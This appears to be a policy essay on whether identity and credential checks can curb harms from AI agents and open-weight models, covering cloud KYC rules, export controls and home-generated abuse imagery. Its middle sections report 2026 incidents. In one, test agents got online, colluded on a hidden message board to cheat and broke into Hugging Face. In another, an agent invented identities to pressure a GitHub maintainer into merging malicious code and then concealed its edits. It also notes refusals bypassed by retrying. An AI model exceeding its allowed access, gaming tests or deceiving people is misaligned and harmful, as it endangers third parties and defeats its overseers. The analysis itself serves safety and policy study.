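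A home model may not be good enough for the job, though. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor is well behind the frontier, and a modest gap in general ability can become a large one in agent work. Qu and colleagues explain that small early mistakes spread through later steps of a long task. Suppose a large model gets 99.5 percent of steps right and a small one 98 percent. On a 100-step task where neither can repair a mistake, the large model would finish 61 percent of the time and the small one 13 percent.

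A small model's mistakes matter less to a scammer than to an honest user. A scammer can accept a model that fails with nine people out of ten, because each attempt uses only a little electricity. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants the booking to be right the first time. Small models may therefore become useful for fraud before most people would trust them with their shopping.

A scammer who wants to run the best open model, or hundreds of agents at once, will probably need to rent hardware from a cloud host. An identity check by the host is therefore more likely to affect an operation of that size than one person with a gaming computer.

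### Rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) later proposed that US hosts apply know-your-customer checks to customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. That plan was about training AI models, not running them. A host can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip once it has been exported. Hosts also bill by the hour for each chip, so they can add up a customer's computation without looking at the customer's data.

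Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Above that level, hosts would verify the customer's owners and directors, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. At the invented price above, a trillion-parameter agent costs about $210,000 a year to host, so $50 million would pay to host nearly 240 of them for a year. In a footnote, Egan and Heim mention an AI that seeks out more compute like a computer worm, and say hosts should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But under their threshold, such an AI could rent a great deal of compute before anyone checked.

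A lower threshold would catch more agents but cost hosts more. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They also write that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Cloud hosts would probably need inspections and fines too, as incorporation firms did.

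In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 order. The rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's plan. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* quotes a definition of cloud services broad enough to include a single rented server. Hosts would not have had to verify Americans, but they would have had to ask every customer enough to work out who was foreign.

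Some companies objected that honest AI developers would move to hosts outside the United States, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The law firm still expected a final rule, but apparently none followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* says the consultation closed in April 2024 and shows no later step. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two presidential orders behind the proposal, President Biden's order on AI.

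A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The threshold still equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 processors, but running a trillion-parameter agent takes only eight. The table compares the three schemes.

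| Scheme | Customers checked | Minimum size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Those who rent enough compute for frontier training | About the compute used to train GPT-4 | Researchers' proposal |
| Commerce Department, 2024 | Foreign customers of US clouds | None | Apparently never made final |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Companies from China, Macau and other listed countries | Roughly 750 H100s | In force |

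The November rule gives the United States some influence over hosts abroad, though it would not stop a scammer in France from renting a server. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include the restricted companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and hosts may also need to learn about their customers' customers.

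In principle, a later rule could use the same control over chips to make foreign hosts identify everyone who rents from them, but its legal basis would be uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to say export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and that a bill to extend the department's authority hasn't become law.

US hosts therefore still seem to have no general duty to identify ordinary customers. The large clouds usually ask for a payment card, so the customer's bank knows the name even if the host never checks it. Qu and colleagues mention that OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and a growing number of cloud services accept crypto instead. A customer who pays one of these from a stablecoin wallet may not have to give a real name.

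### What a host can see

Suppose the woman with the Qwen model rents a server to run a bigger model, and the host checks her passport. The host then knows who she is, how many processors she uses and for how long, but it doesn't normally see the model's inputs or outputs. Egan and Heim note that some hosts sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. They suggest that the type of machine and the hours of use could help a host distinguish training a model from running one. The host couldn't tell from these clues whether the model was translating legal documents or writing scam emails.

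A company that sells answers from an open-weight model is in a better position to watch for fraud because, like any deployer, it handles each request on its own systems. But its customers aren't running local agents.

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power. An agent copying itself might rent machine after machine and load the same very large file onto each. But an ordinary company's software does much the same when it adds servers at busy times, so a host that blocked the pattern would lose legitimate customers.

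Identity checks are more useful after a complaint. If a victim reports the network address behind a scam, the host can find the customer who was using it, close the account and give the police a name. This works only if the agent contacted the victim from the rented server. A customer could run the model on the server and the agent's browser at home, and websites would see only the home address. A scammer could also hide the server's address by sending traffic through another company's network, and the host might never receive a complaint.

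He could also spread his agents over several hosts, so that no single host sees the whole operation. Egan and Heim worry about customers who split up large training projects this way. They would like hosts to share information, but warn that US competition law may restrict it.

### Renting elsewhere or not renting at all

None of these schemes covers people who own their hardware. A government could try to register buyers of powerful graphics cards, but the registry would include many people who play video games and would miss cards people already own.

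Those who do rent can easily move to a host that doesn't check. Copying the 500 GB trillion-parameter model to a new server takes about 67 minutes on a gigabit connection, whereas spam merchants had to wait at least five days for a new merchant account. The server can be in another country, because a slightly slower connection makes little difference to most agents.

Resellers weaken the checks even at hosts that carry them out. According to DWT, the 2024 proposal covered a foreign reseller only if it had a formal business relationship with the US host. It would not have covered a man who rented a server in his own name and sublet it to strangers in a chat group. The host would have had his passport details, but investigators would have had to ask him who was using the server, and he might not have known.

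Criminals can also use other people's machines. A thief who takes over a company's cloud account gets around KYC, because the company has already passed the identity check, and the company pays to run his agent. Hijacked office computers are cheap, but they don't have enough memory to run a large model well, and splitting the model across many of them would make it very slow because their connections are slow. A hijacked server built for AI would work better, though its owner is likely to notice an extra $576 a day in costs.

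## Break-ins and local generation: harms that need no willing counterparty

A company has no chance to demand a credential from someone who breaks into its server, because the intruder never asks to do business with it. In July 2026 AI agents broke into one company's systems, and in a separate incident they tried to trick the maintainers of an open-source project. Other harms begin on the user's own computer, where someone with an open-weight image model can make sexual images of a child without contacting any service.

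Both July incidents show what capable agents can do. But the agents ran on closed models, and the organisations running them held complete logs, which investigators wouldn't have with a local agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

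The agents got online anyway and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, on 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face users' logins exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, download four private code repositories and collect passwords for other internal systems. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

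They also used exposed logins to enter four accounts at four other services, according to an update to OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026). They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote that they found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

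The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says most agents already had the required answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Arbel and colleagues hope that agents will behave well if they have money to lose in a lawsuit, but these agents had no money and cared only about a test score.

### Finding out who did it

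Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity inside its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July, ten days after it began.

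Hugging Face had useful evidence, but making the match also required OpenAI's records. OpenAI found those records partly by luck, because of an alert about agents attacking its own systems in an unrelated attack. Without that alert, the match might have taken much longer. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, its on-call staff investigated suspicious activity and decided that the test could continue.

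Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could at least stop the agents. By 25 July it had ended all use of the research model, and it locked the weights away. No developer can do this with an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded.

In Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, the political scientist Andy Hall imagines a repeat in which the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, on an anonymous host. The victim would still have network addresses and perhaps an account name, but these might lead only to a rented server and a customer who had paid in crypto. No company would come forward with the rest of the evidence.

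Hall expects victims who can't find the operator to blame the model's developer, which could make companies less willing to publish their best models. That would hurt defenders too. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to respond to the attack, apparently because a closed American model's safeguards had interfered. Ball, who expects ownerless agents to exist whatever governments do, suggests in Hyperdimensional that people may need more open-weight models to defend themselves.

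### Fake colleagues on GitHub

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI had a similar problem with its own tests. Its *Incident Report* says AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

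Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate may be a poor guide to ordinary use, because one agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and in some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

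In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful.

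AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI later told GitHub what the agents had done and helped remove what they had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals prevented it.

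AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. The answer matters a great deal for judging Mythos 5, but much less for predicting what criminals will do with open models, because a criminal can tell his agent to deceive people.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months comes from these results.

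Attacks with open models may also be cheaper. One long run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $1.19 but did worse than the other three.

AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so a good score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

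Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether this will happen. The lag is even less useful for predicting when open models will match the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released that model and so there is no date to count from. OpenAI says that many other models, including open ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities". OpenAI has some interest in presenting the incident as an industry-wide problem, but AISI's measurements make the claim plausible.

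Built-in refusals are unlikely to provide the same protection once the lag closes. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times, without retraining the model.

### Which steps a credential check could stop

A break-in usually takes several steps, and some of them do involve asking a service for something. The table separates these from the rest.

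| Step | What happened in July | Could a credential check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a server | The agents ran on machines that OpenAI and AISI already controlled | Yes, if the host checks its customers |
| Opening an account | An agent invented several people on GitHub | Yes, if the site verifies new users |
| Publishing code or data | Agents uploaded files to Hugging Face and proposed code on GitHub | Only if the account is new or the check covers each upload |
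| Sending files to strangers | An agent used an online file-transfer service | Yes, but there are many similar services |
| Using a stolen login | Agents used exposed Hugging Face logins | Not if the login is all the service asks for |
| Using a flaw | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | No |
| Copying data once inside | Agents downloaded private files | No |

When an attacker exploits a flaw, the server runs his command without any step at which it could require a credential. Arbel and colleagues argue for compulsory registration of agents partly because agents can harm strangers, but registration would not have identified who sent the commands to Hugging Face's servers.

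A service can stop a whole attack by blocking a step the attack needs, so in this respect the gatekeeper's job looks easier here than in the earlier arithmetic about fraud. But attackers can often replace the blocked step with another. A strict identity check for new users would have made no difference at Hugging Face, because the agents used other people's accounts.

Hugging Face could also offer an optional check that requires proof from the account owner's own device before every upload. If 90 percent of users had turned this on (an invented figure) and the 14 exposed logins were a random sample, the agents would still have had a 77 percent chance of finding at least one unprotected account. Hugging Face could make the check compulsory, but many people let ordinary programs upload files overnight, when nobody is there to approve the uploads.

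The attack on GitHub is the best case for credentials. The agent was trying to make one person's code look as if several people supported it, and with credentials in place it would have needed a separate verified identity for each supporter. GitHub could make this harder without banning unverified users, by marking which accounts belong to verified people and letting each maintainer decide how much weight to give the others. Programmers who prefer a pseudonym could keep using one. An attacker could still borrow a few identities, though, and a verified person can also submit malicious code.

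In July, the maintainer stopped the attack by rejecting the code, a defense that works whoever sends it. AISI recommends ordinary security measures, such as checking outside code carefully. Companies can also fix flaws and cancel exposed logins without knowing whether the next intruder will be a person or an agent.

Credentials wouldn't have helped much with tracing either. The storage account that connected the two investigations belonged to someone whose login the agents had found online, so a verified name on it would have identified another victim.

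### Abuse images made at home

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open-source models are still offenders' preferred tool for generating such material, because they run locally and nobody moderates them. In some dark web forums, members warn each other not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use these services.

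This is unusually direct evidence of displacement. These offenders take the risk of supervision seriously, and they respond by using models that nobody supervises.

In 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, excluding videos, it assessed 6,310 images that met the legal definition, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

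These numbers cover only what the IWF's analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. They don't show how many of the images came from local models, and they exclude anything that stayed on its maker's computer. The IWF says it can't see a substantial share of the material, which is on offline devices and encrypted networks. AI material is still a small part of all the abuse material the IWF deals with.

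A gatekeeper can act only when someone shares the material. Platforms can compare uploads with a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that analysts have already identified. A newly generated image has no hash on the list, as Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026) explains, so this check misses it until somebody finds the image and adds its hash. Someone with a model at home can produce new images faster than analysts can find them.

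An agent credential would add little to this check, because the uploader is usually a person rather than an agent. Verifying everyone who uploads pictures would make offenders easier to trace on ordinary websites, but it would greatly reduce everyone else's privacy. It would not help in a private forum run by offenders.

Offenders who sell what they make need a way to get paid. A card network can act against these sellers much as Visa acted against spam pharmacies. But the IWF quotes an advertisement from a seller who accepts only Litecoin, a cryptocurrency with no issuer that could freeze the money.

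Offenders also trade the tools. In December 2025 the IWF found 202 models adapted for this purpose on a single dark web forum, some of them to produce likenesses of known victims. Model-hosting websites can remove such files when they find them, but copies already downloaded keep working offline.

If the images show a real person, the victim may find out and report them. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these reports may involve ordinary photo editing instead of AI.

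Adults are victims too. The IWF describes networks on the messaging app Telegram that spread thousands of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, with victims at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. Telegram could have closed those groups, but it could not have stopped a man who made such pictures of a colleague and kept them to himself, perhaps without her ever finding out.

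Criminal law can apply to him without a gatekeeper. South Korea responded by making it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Britain bans AI-generated child abuse images and has made it illegal to adapt a model to create them or to distribute such a model. In the United States, a district court has ruled that the constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production. Even where the law is strict, police need a reason to search someone's computer, and a person who shares nothing rarely gives them one.

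### Operators with a government behind them

Most of the checks proposed for agents eventually rely on a government document, such as a passport or a driving licence. A government that wants to run harmful agents can issue a genuine passport to a person who doesn't exist. A registry would find nothing wrong with it, because the state really did issue it. The government also has its own computers, so it doesn't need to rent any from a host that checks customers.

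North Korea has got past identity checks on a large scale without using its own passports. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced an eight-and-a-half-year prison sentence for Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers posed as Americans using 68 stolen identities. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the work seemed to come from the United States. The scheme brought in over $17 million for her and the North Korean government.

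The workers were people, but a registry of agents would also have to decide whether an applicant was the person named in the documents. These employers were paying salaries and giving strangers access to their systems, so they had more reason to be careful than a registry that issues credentials for free. The case doesn't show how many other employers turned the workers away.

If a registry refused documents from governments it distrusts, it would shut out honest citizens of those countries. The refusal also wouldn't have stopped this scheme, because the stolen identities were American. Investigators traced the laptops to Chapman and she was convicted, but a government that sends such workers abroad or online has little reason to hand them over for trial.
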